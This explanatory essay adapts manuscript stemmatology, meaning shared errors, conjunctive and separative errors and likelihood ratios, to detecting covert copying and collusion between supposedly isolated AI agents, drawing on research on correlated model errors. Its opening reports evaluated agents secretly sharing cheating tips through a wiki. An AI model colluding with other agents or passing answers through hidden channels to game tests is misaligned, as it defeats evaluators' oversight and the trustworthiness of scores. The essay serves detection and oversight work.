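# Inferring hidden information sharing between AI agents from shared errors and variants

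## Manuscripts, AI agents and the reasons two texts agree

Stemmatology is the branch of textual criticism that works out which copies of a text descend from which, mainly from the mistakes they share. When two manuscripts contain the same unlikely error, scholars infer that one was copied from the other, or that both drew on a lost manuscript that already contained it. The same inference might apply to AI agents. Companies and researchers often run many agents on one task and try to keep them apart, and if two of them return the same odd mistake, it raises the question of whether information passed between them. The question became practical in 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a German wiki to share tips on cheating, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

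### How a copied text changes

Before printing, people copied a text by hand from an older manuscript, which scholars call the exemplar. The new copy could become the exemplar for another, and each copyist passed on most of the earlier changes and added a few. Roelli (2020), in *Handbook of Stemmatology*, calls this "descent with modification" and notes that biologists face the same problem with living things.

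Copyists made fairly regular kinds of errors. The *Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum* (2015), a glossary by the Studia Stemmatologica research network, lists fourteen kinds of change, nine of them generally unintended. A copyist may skip from one line to another that starts with the same word and leave out the passage between them. A copyist who memorizes a whole phrase before writing it down may substitute a synonym or change the word order. Copyists also replaced rare words with familiar ones. In one manuscript of the Roman writer Petronius, the name *Athana* became *Sathana*, presumably because a Christian scribe was thinking of Satan.

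Other changes were deliberate. A copyist might repair what looked like a fault in the exemplar, and a doctor copying a medical treatise for his own use might put in the terms he preferred. Textual critics commonly call both accidents and intended improvements "errors", because both move the text away from its original form.

Scholars call each surviving copy of a text a witness, a term borrowed from the law courts. Studia Stemmatologica extends the term to printed books and even to recordings of folk tales, so it can also apply, with little change, to the recorded output of one AI agent. A locus is a place, such as a single letter or a group of words, where witnesses can differ and a reader can compare them. The competing forms at a locus are its variants, whether right or wrong.

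Scholars use the pattern of variants to draw a stemma, a family tree of the witnesses. The Swedish scholar Carl Johan Schlyter seems to have published the first in 1827. The online lexicon entry *Stemma*, by Caroline Macé and Philipp Roelli, describes it as a tree-like graph that represents a hypothesis about how the witnesses are related. A stemma includes lost manuscripts as well as surviving ones, and new evidence can overturn it.

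### Three manuscripts of a Roman satire

Seneca wrote the *Apocolocyntosis*, a satire on the emperor Claudius, just after Claudius died in AD 54. Its three main manuscripts date from between the ninth and the twelfth centuries. Scholars label them S (now in St. Gallen), V (Valenciennes) and L (London). Paolo Chiesa discusses them in his chapter of Roelli's handbook, and four of the passages he examines are enough to show how scholars construct a stemma.

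| Locus | Seneca's wording | S | V | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a low stage farce, first word | *Fabam* | *fama(m)* | *fama(m)* | *fama(m)* |
| Name of the farce, second word | *mimum* | *mimum* | *nimium* | *nimium* |
| Augustus on the murdered men, "and so illustrious" | *ac talibus* | *ac talibus* | *actibus* | *actibus* |
| Claudius throwing dice from a rattling box | *missurus erat resonante* | *missurus fratrae sonante* | correct | correct |

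In the dice scene, S has nonsense where V and L have good Latin. The copyists of V and L could hardly have produced the correct words from S, so S is not their ancestor. V has errors that rule it out as the ancestor of L, and L is too young to be the ancestor of either. So none of the three descends from another.

V and L nevertheless share *actibus*, a senseless misreading of *ac talibus*. Chiesa concludes that an earlier manuscript, now lost, already contained it, and that V and L both inherited it from there. All three witnesses have *fama(m)*, "fame", in place of a theatrical term that medieval copyists probably did not understand, which points to a still older lost manuscript behind the whole group. Scholars give lost manuscripts Greek letters, and the stemma looks like this:

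```
        O    Seneca's original (lost)
        |
        ω    lost copy with "fama(m)"
       / \
      S   α    lost copy with "actibus"
         / \
        V   L
```

The remaining locus is weaker evidence. *Mimum* was an uncommon word, and *nimium* ("too much") was a very common one that looks much like it, so two copyists could each have made that slip independently. Chiesa does not accept it as proof of kinship on its own. The same pair of manuscripts can therefore agree in one error by inheritance and in another by accident.

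### What an AI agent is

An AI agent, in this setting, is a large language model that uses tools to work on a task and has some freedom to choose its next step. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, following patterns it learned by training on a very large body of writing. Those patterns are stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that normally stays fixed while the model runs.

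One set of weights can run many times at once, and each run is a separate instance. Each instance starts with its own instructions, called the prompt. It also has its own context, which is all the text the model can take into account at that moment, including the prompt, any documents it has opened and its own earlier output. It usually has tools as well, such as web search or file storage. Like scribes with the same schooling who sit in different rooms, instances have identical weights, but what one reads during the task reaches the others only if some channel carries it there.

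Models with identical weights can give different answers, because a model normally picks each next word partly at random. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model Anthropic released in 2024, for past values of American economic indicators such as unemployment. The replies varied from run to run, so they asked each question ten times and averaged the results. Changing the "temperature", a setting that should control how random the replies are, made almost no difference.

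Averaging of this kind is one reason to keep agents apart. If the errors of ten runs are unrelated, the variance of the average (a measure of its scatter) is a tenth of the variance of a single run. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.5, it is 55 percent, so half of the reduction is lost. Similarly, in a vote among agents, ten identical answers are little more evidence than one if nine of the agents copied the tenth.

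People also use one agent to check another. A second agent that recalculates a figure from the raw data can catch an error in the first calculation, but one that has already seen the first result may repeat that error.

Test scores depend more directly on keeping agents separate. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scored four agents on whether their estimates of sixteen economic indicators improved on the Bloomberg consensus, a summary of professional forecasts. For the unemployment rate, the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, only matched the consensus. A ranking like this is informative only if each agent produced its own estimates. If one had been able to read another's, its score would partly have measured its access to a better forecaster.

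### Three ways to the same wrong figure

Suppose someone runs two agents, A and B, separately and asks each for a table of the official US unemployment rate for every month of 2025. Both enter 4.5 percent for October.

That entry is wrong and should have been left blank. According to PBS's *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*, the US Labor Department could not carry out the household survey behind the October rate because the federal government had shut down, and it could not do the survey afterwards. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tests how well language models judge the limits of their own knowledge, therefore lists the October 2025 observation as unavailable. A and B have the same error at the same locus, which could have happened in three ways.

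**Each agent reached the number independently.** Agent A finds published unemployment rates for September and November and fills in October with a number that fits between them. Agent B does the same. Language models are prone to similar errors even when no figure is missing. Crane and colleagues found that their model blended the value for one period with values for earlier and later ones, and also mixed first-published figures with later revisions. The unemployment rate usually moves slowly and the government publishes it to one decimal place, so only a few numbers look plausible for any given month, and two agents that guess sensibly will often choose the same one.

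**Both agents used a common source.** Perhaps a website printed somebody's estimate of 4.5 percent without labelling it as an estimate, and both agents opened that page. Perhaps the person who wrote the prompts pasted the same half-finished table into both. The common source can also be in the training data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) showed in *The Memorization Problem* that language models can recall exact economic and financial values from before their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data end. They studied correct values, but a model could presumably memorize a wrong figure in the same way if it appeared often enough in the training text. A and B would then agree as V and L do in *actibus*, with no contact between them.

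**One agent copied the other.** A enters 4.5 percent and saves its table in a folder that B can open, and B takes the number from there. The number may also reach B indirectly, if A posts its table on a public page that B later finds through a search, or if a third agent summarises A's work and passes the summary on. A web page containing the figure is a common source if an outsider put the figure there before the task began. If A put it there during the task and B read it, B copied from A through the page.

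The distinction between a lone mistake and a common source is blurry, especially for agents with identical weights. If both agents fill gaps with a middle value because they had the same training, their agreement could count as either. Copying is much more clearly defined. If B would still have written 4.5 percent had A never run, B did not depend on A for that figure, whatever else the two have in common. If B's entry would have changed because A's output was missing, there was copying.

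This affects how much of the study of manuscripts carries over to AI agents. A textual critic who traces V and L to a lost common ancestor has succeeded, since the aim is to recover what Seneca wrote and the ancestor is closer to it. For someone investigating A and B, a common ancestor is the innocent explanation. The investigator also has to rule out, or at least show to be improbable, every prompt, web page and training text from which both agents could have taken the figure separately.

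Different agreements within the same document can have different explanations. A and B might share a wrong October rate because both guessed, and a misspelt column heading because both prompts contained it. The documents therefore have to be compared locus by locus, as Seneca's manuscripts do.

### Copying, covert copying and collusion

Copying, in the sense used so far, means only that one output depends on another. Many systems rely on it, and it is not in itself a breach. For example, when one agent drafts a table and a second receives the draft and adds to it, any error in the draft may well appear in the final version.

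Copying is covert, whatever the agents' motives, when it happens through a channel that the people in charge of the agents did not authorise or did not know about. If they include A's table in B's instructions, the copying is open, but if B finds the table in a temporary folder that an engineer forgot to close off, it is covert, even though neither agent hid anything and no instruction forbade B to look.

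Collusion also implies a shared aim. A and B would be colluding if they exchanged answers so that both could pass a test that one of them would otherwise have failed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, lists collusion as a separate category from miscoordination and conflict. Its case studies include algorithmic collusion among petrol stations in Germany. Petrol prices are on public display, so pricing programs can collude by reacting to one another's prices, without a hidden channel or covert copying. Covert copying can also occur without collusion, for example if B reads A's folder while A works on its table and has no record of B.

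Shared errors help establish only whether copying took place. B's table would contain the same 4.5 percent whether B received A's file openly, found it in an unsecured folder or obtained it under some arrangement with A. To establish that the channel was covert, an investigator needs to know which files and sites each agent was allowed to use, and which of those files and sites the people in charge knew about. A charge of collusion requires evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve, such as messages in which they agree on a plan.

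## Why a shared error can be evidence of copying

Inferring copying from a shared error depends on three premises. First, agreement on a correct reading is weak evidence of copying. Second, two writers are very unlikely to make certain errors independently. Third, such errors tend to survive copying. If all three hold, texts that share such an error are probably connected. Textual critics developed this argument for manuscripts, and each premise needs some adjustment to apply to AI agents.

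### The premises

Careful copyists reproduce the text in front of them, so they will all preserve the author's wording even if they never see one another's work. Their agreement shows only that they were transmitting the same text. Similarly, if two agents look up the US unemployment rate the government published for a given month, both should return that figure, whether or not they were in contact.

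Errors in academic references can also reveal copying. Some authors copy a reference from another paper without opening the work it cites. In *Automated plagiarism*, Martin (2026) calls this secondary-source plagiarism and considers it difficult to detect. A correct reference looks the same whether or not the author opened the work, but Martin notes that a mistake in a copied reference is a telltale sign.

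Some shared errors, however, are weak evidence of copying because several copyists could easily make them independently. Paolo Chiesa, in Roelli's handbook, gives the example of leaving one name out of a list of similar names. Textual critics call errors that can arise more than once polygenetic, and they call a polygenetic error that two writers have both made a coincident error. Errors that follow from the physical state of one particular manuscript are much stronger evidence. The German classicist Paul Maas (1927), in *Textkritik*, mentions damage that destroyed a few letters in an exemplar. If a later copy lacks the same letters and its own page is intact, hardly anything but the damage could explain the gap. Maas also mentions a copyist who skipped one line of a prose text, where the line did not form a unit of sense. A single passage of this sort can be enough to show that one manuscript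 came from another.

The third premise is that the error survives later copying. Later copyists will correct an obvious slip of grammar, so a critic who grouped manuscripts by such a slip would leave out the copies whose scribes had corrected it. The error therefore has to be hard to notice or hard to repair, as *fama(m)* was in Seneca's satire. Gaps in a text are often conspicuous, but Maas observed that they tend to pass from copy to copy, since a scribe with only one exemplar cannot supply the missing words.

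The most useful errors are unlikely to be made twice independently, yet look ordinary enough to survive copying. A glaring absurdity is unlikely to occur to two writers, but the next reader will probably remove it. Inconspicuous slips survive well but are often easy to make, so two agents may make the same one independently. Suppose agent A invents a figure and adds a note to its unemployment table stating that the July survey covered 61,742 households. Another agent is very unlikely to invent the same five digits, and one that read A's note would see nothing wrong with it.

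Even a perfect example establishes only a connection, which may run in either direction or through a common source.

### Errors that join witnesses and errors that separate them

Maas reduced the procedure to a set of rules. If a witness has all the errors of another surviving witness and at least one more of its own, it descends from that witness. If two witnesses share errors that no other witness has, and each also has an error of its own, both descend from a lost exemplar that the others do not descend from. Maas assumed that each copyist used only one exemplar and introduced some errors. He made an exception for errors that two copyists could have made independently.

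Maas called the errors that can support such conclusions *Leitfehler*, which English-speaking scholars translate as indicative errors. He divided them into two kinds. The earliest known definitions are in a one-page typescript of October 1935, which Ziffer first published in *Stemmatologisches* (2021). Maas expanded the page into an article in 1937 and later added it to his book as an appendix.

A **conjunctive error** links two witnesses because both have it, a third does not, and it is of a kind that two copyists are highly unlikely to make independently. The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive*, an entry in its online lexicon of stemmatology, takes an example from a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. Manuscript N has *causa quod omnia existentia sint*, roughly "the cause of all existing things being", while manuscripts T and S have *divina*, "divine", in place of *omnia*, "all". If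 other errors show that neither T nor S descends from the other, the shared *divina* points to a lost manuscript from which both descend. The example is a little less secure than it looks because Aquinas was commenting on a book about the names of God, so copyists would have had the word *divina* in mind, and two of them might conceivably have made the same slip. A critic would want to see other errors shared by T and S before relying on this one.

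A **separative error** is an error in witness A that witness B lacks and that no copyist working between them could have removed by conjecture. It shows that B does not descend from A. The University of Helsinki's *Error, separative* illustrates this with two manuscripts of Seneca's letters, again labelled S and T. Where S correctly reports that a man died *viridis*, "in his prime", T has *viribus*, a form of the word for "strength". A few words later, T correctly has *executus*, for a man who "carried out" the duties of a good citizen, but S has *secutus*, "followed". Each manuscript lacks an error found in the other, so neither descends from the other. The entry adds that the correct word must not be a scribe's own repair. This condition matters for *secutus*, which differs from the correct word by only two letters, so an attentive reader of Latin might well have corrected it.

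A stemma needs both separative and conjunctive errors. For three witnesses, two of them on one branch, as with the manuscripts of Seneca's satire, Maas's typescript lists five errors. Each witness must have a separative error, to show that none is the ancestor of another. The two on the same branch must also share a separative error, which shows that the third does not descend from their lost exemplar, and a conjunctive error, which shows that the exemplar existed. One shared error can show both. Ziffer (2020), who translated the page into Italian, also preserves a remark relevant to agents. Maas accepted a longer series of common errors of any kind in place of a single conjunctive error, and thought the series was stronger proof.

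The name "Lachmann's method", which many scholars use for the whole procedure, gives Karl Lachmann (1793–1851) too much credit. Lachmann made the genealogical approach famous with his edition of the Roman poet Lucretius, in which he reconstructed the supposed earliest manuscript of the poem. Johann Albrecht Bengel had already investigated how manuscripts of the Greek New Testament were related in 1734. Lachmann was also not responsible for the rule that only shared errors establish families. Paolo Trovato, in Roelli's handbook, follows the classicist Michael Reeve in naming Gaston Paris as the first editor to apply that rule systematically, in an 1872 edition of the Old French *Life of Saint Alexis*. The oldest thorough statement of the rule that Trovato knows of is by Lejay, from 1888.

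### The argument as a ratio

Maas wrote of what was "highly improbable" without quantifying it, and critics have mostly relied on experience to decide which errors are indicative. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* reports that some scholars regard whether an error is indicative as a matter of degree and have tried to give variants different weights. A likelihood ratio quantifies that degree by dividing the probability of the evidence if copying happened by its probability if copying did not happen.

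Take one variant in agent A's output. Let p be its base rate, the probability that an agent without contact produces the same variant at that locus. Let c be the probability that an agent copying from A takes this variant over. If B did not copy, B has the variant with probability p. If B did copy, B can have it in two ways, either by taking it from A (probability c) or by passing over A's version and then producing the same thing unaided (probability (1 − c) × p). The ratios are therefore:

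```
B has the variant:     [c + (1 − c)p] / p              =  c/p + (1 − c)

B lacks the variant:   [(1 − c)(1 − p)] / (1 − p)      =  1 − c
```

The following values assume that a copying agent copies half of what it sees, so c = 0.5. The base rates are invented for illustration.

| Variant in A's table | p | Ratio if B has it | Ratio if B lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up count of 61,742 households | 0.001 | about 500 | 0.5 |
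| Plausible guess for a missing month | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Published rate, entered correctly | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.5 |

The premises can be stated as conditions on p and c. A right answer usually has a high p, and it would take about 240 agreements of the last kind, with no disagreements, to match the evidence from one shared household count. An error that is unlikely to occur twice has a low p, and one that survives copying has a c well above zero. If copying agents corrected nearly every error they copied, so that c was 0.01, even the household count would give a ratio of only 11.

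Maas's separative error corresponds to c = 1. A medieval copyist who reproduced a whole text from one exemplar, and could not repair a certain error in it, was practically bound to repeat the error. If the error is missing, the ratio is 1 − c, or zero, and descent is ruled out. But an agent that opens another agent's file may copy only one number from it, so a missing error lowers the odds of copying without reducing them to zero. Separative errors can show that B's table is not a faithful copy of A's, but not that B took nothing from it.

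### Ten odd variants, three of them shared

Suppose A's output contains ten odd variants and B has three of them. If the loci are independent, the ratios for the separate variants can simply be multiplied. With c = 0.5, three shared variants and seven unshared ones give:

```
p = 0.001:    500.5³ × 0.5⁷  ≈  980,000

p = 0.1:        5.5³ × 0.5⁷  ≈  1.3
```

The shared error is overwhelming evidence of copying in the first case and almost worthless in the second, although the two outputs would look identical side by side.

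To get the odds of copying after comparing two agents' outputs, an investigator multiplies the likelihood ratio by the prior odds, which are the odds of copying before the comparison. These prior odds can be very low. A group of 142 agents contains about 10,000 pairs, so an investigator who expects one pair to have been in contact should start with odds of about 1 to 10,000 for any particular pair.

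| Base rate p of each variant | Likelihood ratio | Odds of copying, starting from 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 980,000 | 98 to 1 in favour |
| 0.01 | about 1,000 | 10 to 1 against |
| 0.1 | about 1.3 | 7,700 to 1 against |

The odds are even when p is a little under 0.005. Calling the three errors "odd" doesn't establish whether p is above or below that value, and few people could tell by inspection whether one agent in a thousand or one in a hundred would make a given mistake. The risk of mistaking chance for copying is greatest when there are many pairs to search. If p is 0.1, about 7 percent of pairs will share three or more of ten variants by chance, or about 700 pairs out of 10,000. Estimating p requires control runs in which the same agent does the same task and contact is known to be impossible. These runs should use the same prompt and allow the same access to web pages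 that B had, because otherwise a high ratio may reflect only a common source.

The value of c also matters, though usually less. If copying agents adopted 90 percent of what they saw, the seven variants that B lacks would be hard to explain, and the ratio at p = 0.001 would fall from 980,000 to 73. If they adopted 30 percent, it would rise to about 2.2 million.

The multiplication is valid only if the loci are independent, both with and without copying. In either case, finding one of the variants in B must not make another more or less likely. A single mistake with several consequences violates this condition. Suppose A invents the household count, uses it to calculate the number of unemployed people in the sample, and then calculates a margin of error from that number. All three numbers are wrong, but A made only one mistake, and an agent that happened to invent the same count would also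 get the other two wrong. If these are the three variants that B shares, they should count once, and the ratio at p = 0.001 becomes 500.5 × 0.5⁷, or about 3.9. Starting from odds of 1 to 10,000, the odds are then roughly 2,600 to 1 against copying, whereas counting the three separately gives 98 to 1 in favour.

The same mistake can also understate the case for copying, as it would if the seven variants that B lacks all came from one slip but were counted separately. Maas's preference for a series of errors also depends on the errors having arisen separately. If they did, three shared errors that each have a base rate of 0.05 give a ratio of about 1,150, more than twice that of the household count alone.

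### Useless similarities in biology

Biologists make a similar inference when they conclude from shared traits that two species have a common ancestor. *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (Sober, 2010) discusses a passage in which Darwin called adaptive traits "almost valueless" for working out descent. Sharks and dolphins both have a torpedo shape, but we would expect natural selection to produce that shape in large ocean predators whether or not they were related. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, and in humans the tailbone is useless. Since usefulness cannot explain why humans have one, the similarity is good evidence of common ancestry. A right answer resembles the torpedo shape, because agents that never shared information can arrive at it for the same good reason.

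Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, put the argument into mathematical form. In their basic model, the likelihood ratio of common to separate ancestry for two species that share a trait is:

```
1 + [(1 − p)/p] × e^(−2rt)
```

Here p is the probability that a species has the trait, t is the time since the two lines split, and r is a rate at which traits change. The ratio for copying agents rearranges to 1 + [(1 − p)/p] × c, which is the same expression with c in place of the exponential term. The exponential term is the probability that nothing has replaced the trait on either line since the split, so both formulas combine the rarity of a variant with its chance of surviving.

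The formula also shows where Darwin's rule fails. Sober and Steel find that the rule holds under directional selection, which pushes a population towards a new trait. Harmful similarities are then the best evidence, followed by neutral and then useful ones. Under stabilising selection, which keeps a trait as it is, a useful similarity is better evidence than a neutral one. Biologists regard the genetic code shared by nearly all organisms as strong evidence of common ancestry, even though the code is vital to every one of them. Sober and Steel suggest that stabilising selection explains why, and that it also explains the similar framework of bones in a human hand and a bat's wing. Stabilising selection slows change, which raises the chance of survival without necessarily raising p. These results come from a simple model in which the chance of changing to a given trait does not depend on the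 present trait, and Sober and Steel say that other models need exploring.

A program that several agents write in parts could contain something comparable. If agent A numbers the subtasks in an unusual order and agent B builds its work on that order, B has to keep it or its part will stop working. The order is useful to B only because A chose it first. It could be better evidence of copying than a misspelling, which B might correct.

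A similarity can even count against a connection. Sober and Steel construct an example with a trait that has three forms. On one line of descent, form 2 readily develops from form 1 but never from form 3, and on the other line the reverse is true. Nearly all ancestors have form 1 or form 3, in equal numbers. Both species are therefore much less likely to have form 2 if they share an ancestor (a probability of about 0.02) than if they have separate ancestors (0.26). Agents could produce the same reversal if they divided a list of options among themselves and each avoided options another had already chosen. Two agents choosing the same option would then suggest that they had not been in contact.

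### Does the evidence have to be an error?

The likelihood ratio depends only on how often agents without contact produce the variant and how often copying agents adopt it, not on whether the variant is true. Textual critics require an "error" to be secondary, meaning that it arose during copying. Roelli explains in the introduction to his handbook that only secondary readings can define a family of witnesses, because the original wording may appear on any branch.

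The outputs of separate agents do not descend from an original text, so this reason for setting aside correct readings does not apply to them. Shared correct answers are still poor evidence of copying because correct answers tend to be common. A correct answer that only one isolated run in a thousand reached would have the same ratio as the household count, but its base rate would be harder to trust. B might have reached the answer without copying, by spending longer on the problem than the control runs did or by finding a better method. It is hard to think of an equally good explanation for B arriving at 61,742 households.

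Arbitrary variants are neither right nor wrong. Two agents can put the columns of a table in the same unexpected order, give a file the same odd name or phrase a footnote identically. A copying agent has no reason to correct such details, so they can survive copying when an error that a capable model would notice might not. But an agent that needs only a figure may have no reason to keep them either, and then c is low.

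The larger difficulty is knowing whether a choice was arbitrary for the agent that made it. A column order that looks to a human reader like one of hundreds of possibilities may be the one a particular model nearly always uses. Its base rate for that model would then be close to 1, and two agents running the model that both used it would provide no more evidence of contact than if both had entered a published figure correctly.

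## When separate agents make the same mistake

Copyists who never saw each other's work often made the same mistakes, so textual critics disregard whole classes of variants. Separate runs of a language model also often make the same mistakes. Researchers have now measured this, and some errors that look odd to a human reader have high base rates.

### Slips that many copyists make

The University of Helsinki's *Polygenesis* explains that the same change can arise more than once by pure chance, or because the circumstances favour a certain kind of error. Most of the variants that critics discount come from habit and circumstance. Medieval scribes routinely wrote *e* for the classical Latin *ae*, and *ci* for *ti*, so two manuscripts that both have *nuncius* for *nuntius* ("messenger") may share nothing but their period. When a group of letters is immediately repeated, a copyist's eye easily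 skips from the first to the second, turning *defendendum* ("to be defended") into *defendum*. Scribes also swapped synonyms. They abbreviated both *igitur* and *ergo*, two common Latin words for "therefore", to a *g* with a small letter above it, so a copyist could easily expand one as the other.

Bordalejo and Robinson note in *Manuscripts with few significant introduced variants* that scholars commonly see coincidences of this kind as one of two things that make it difficult, or even impossible, to sort manuscripts into families. The other is contamination, where one manuscript combines readings from several.

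Even a shared variant several words long can have arisen more than once. In some of the oldest manuscripts of Luke's gospel, the Lord's Prayer begins simply with "Father". Many later copies have "Our Father in heaven", as in Matthew's gospel. Copyists knew Matthew's version by heart, and any of them could have added the missing words from memory.

Biologists call the same phenomenon convergent evolution, and it can mislead them even when they compare molecules instead of body shapes. Dolphins and some bats both find their way by echoes, although their common ancestor did not. In 2010 two research teams reported that prestin, a protein in the inner ear, had changed in several of the same places in both groups. A family tree based on prestin alone places dolphins among the bats. Biologists avoid that mistake by comparing many genes unrelated to hearing.

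### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers encountered coincident errors long before language models existed. Some had proposed making critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each result. The method works best if the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

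Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Some programmers had taken the same shortcut and compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic but can give a wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. The programmers could make this mistake without copying one another, because the specification required all of them to write a calculation where it was easy to make.

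### The arithmetic of joint error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. Let p1 and p2 be the proportions of questions that each gets wrong, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their errors:

```
P(both wrong) = p1·p2 + ρ · √(p1(1 − p1)) · √(p2(1 − p2))
```

To derive the formula, let E1 be 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E2 likewise for the second. The average of E1 is p1, and its standard deviation is √(p1(1 − p1)). The product E1·E2 equals 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the probability of joint error. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which here is P(both wrong) − p1·p2. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Solving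 for P(both wrong) gives the formula, in which the first term is the probability of joint error if the models' errors were independent and the second is the excess.

Suppose one model is wrong on 10 percent of questions and the other on 5 percent, the error rates that Gorbett and colleagues use in their illustration. The two standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.218, and their product is 0.0654.

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Multiple of the independent rate |
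|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 4.4 |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 5.7 |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5.0% | 10 |

Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They tested 15 models from five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on five sets of true and false statements. These correlations are for the errors of probes, not errors in the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. A different type of probe gave 0.42 and 0.35. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, errors in the written answers had an average correlation of 0.25 over all pairs, close to the 0.28 for the first type of probe.

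Models from different families therefore had less correlated errors, but they accepted the same false statements about as often. With the first type of probe, pairs from the same family both erred on 9.8 percent of false statements, compared with 8.9 percent for pairs from different families. With the second type, the rates were 8.4 and 8.9 percent. Correlation affects only one of the two terms in the formula, and a partner from another family may make more errors. So an investigator cannot assume that two agents are unlikely to err together just because different companies built their models.

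The formula also gives the chance that one agent is wrong when the other is. In the example with a correlation of 0.36, the second model is wrong on 5 percent of all questions, but on 29 percent of those the first model gets wrong. An investigator looking for copying starts from the first model's errors, so the relevant figure is 29 percent.

### From being wrong to being wrong in the same way

On a true-or-false question, two agents that are both wrong have necessarily given the same answer. On any other question they can be wrong in different ways, and a shared error requires one more step:

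```
P(same wrong answer) = P(both wrong) × P(same answer, given that both are wrong)
```

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the last factor on two sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. The HuggingFace leaderboard set has 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The set from Stanford's Helm leaderboard has 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options each.

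| Collection | Agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement if they chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance in every pair on HuggingFace and in 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm. One pair of models from different companies did so almost every time. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

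Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Suppose that on a four-option question 70 percent of wrong answers go to one option, 20 percent to another and 10 percent to the third. Two models that err independently will then agree in 54 percent of cases (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), which is not far below the Helm average. Much of the measured agreement could therefore come from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. A shared error on such a question is still poor evidence of copying, because agents without contact are likely to choose the same answer.

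Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more in their errors, even after controlling for whether the models came from the same company. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while a shared company added only 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6, while accuracy added about 1.4. This may be because accurate models avoid careless errors and get only the most misleading questions wrong. If so, investigators will have fewer errors to compare as agents improve, and a larger share of those errors will coincide.

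Newer models show the pattern even more strongly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models had no internet access and ran at temperature zero, which should make answers as repeatable as possible. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If this is the share that picked the most popular wrong option, two failing models chosen at random would agree about three-quarters of the time.

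A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, though, at least one model had the right answer. Similarity in the models' answers was more closely associated with similar ability than with a shared maker. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

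The hardest questions in the Colombian test show how the wording of a task can produce a shared error. When the correct answer was of the form "both" or "none of the above", models repeatedly chose a concrete, plausible option instead. Some questions depended on a document that the prompt did not include. One had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", an inconsistency that several rounds of expert review had missed. If a test's answer key is wrong, capable agents that answer correctly will all appear to make the same error.

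Accounting for these findings can greatly reduce a likelihood ratio. Suppose A and B have chosen the same wrong option on a four-option question. As before, B is wrong on 5 percent of all questions, and a copying agent adopts half of what it sees. An investigator who assumes independent errors and equally tempting options would calculate a base rate of 0.05 × 1/3, or 1.7 percent, and a ratio of about 30. With a correlation of 0.36 and agreement of 60 percent, the base rate is 0.29 × 0.6, or 17 percent, and the ratio is only 3.4. These numbers come from different tests and are only illustrative, but they show that the naive calculation can be wrong by a factor of nine.

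### Fresh runs of one model

Agents working on the same task often run the same model, so an investigator needs fresh runs of that model as controls. The best data from such runs concern software packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Language models sometimes refer to packages that do not exist when they write code.

*We Have a Package for You!* (2024) tested how often invented package names recur, on models that are now old. It reran 500 prompts that had each produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent. An investigator who finds an odd name in A's output needs to know how likely B is to invent it independently. The test measures almost exactly that, because it starts from names a model has already invented once.

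The split into two extremes matters more than any average. A name that almost never recurs could be excellent evidence of copying, but one that recurs in nine runs out of ten is almost worthless, because its likelihood ratio is only about 1.06 if copying agents adopt half of what they see.

Different models invent the same package names less often. In the 2024 tests of 16 models, 81 percent of the invented names each came from only one model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the work with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Together they invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. Over half of those 104 were one character away from a real package's name, much like the small slips that textual critics discount.

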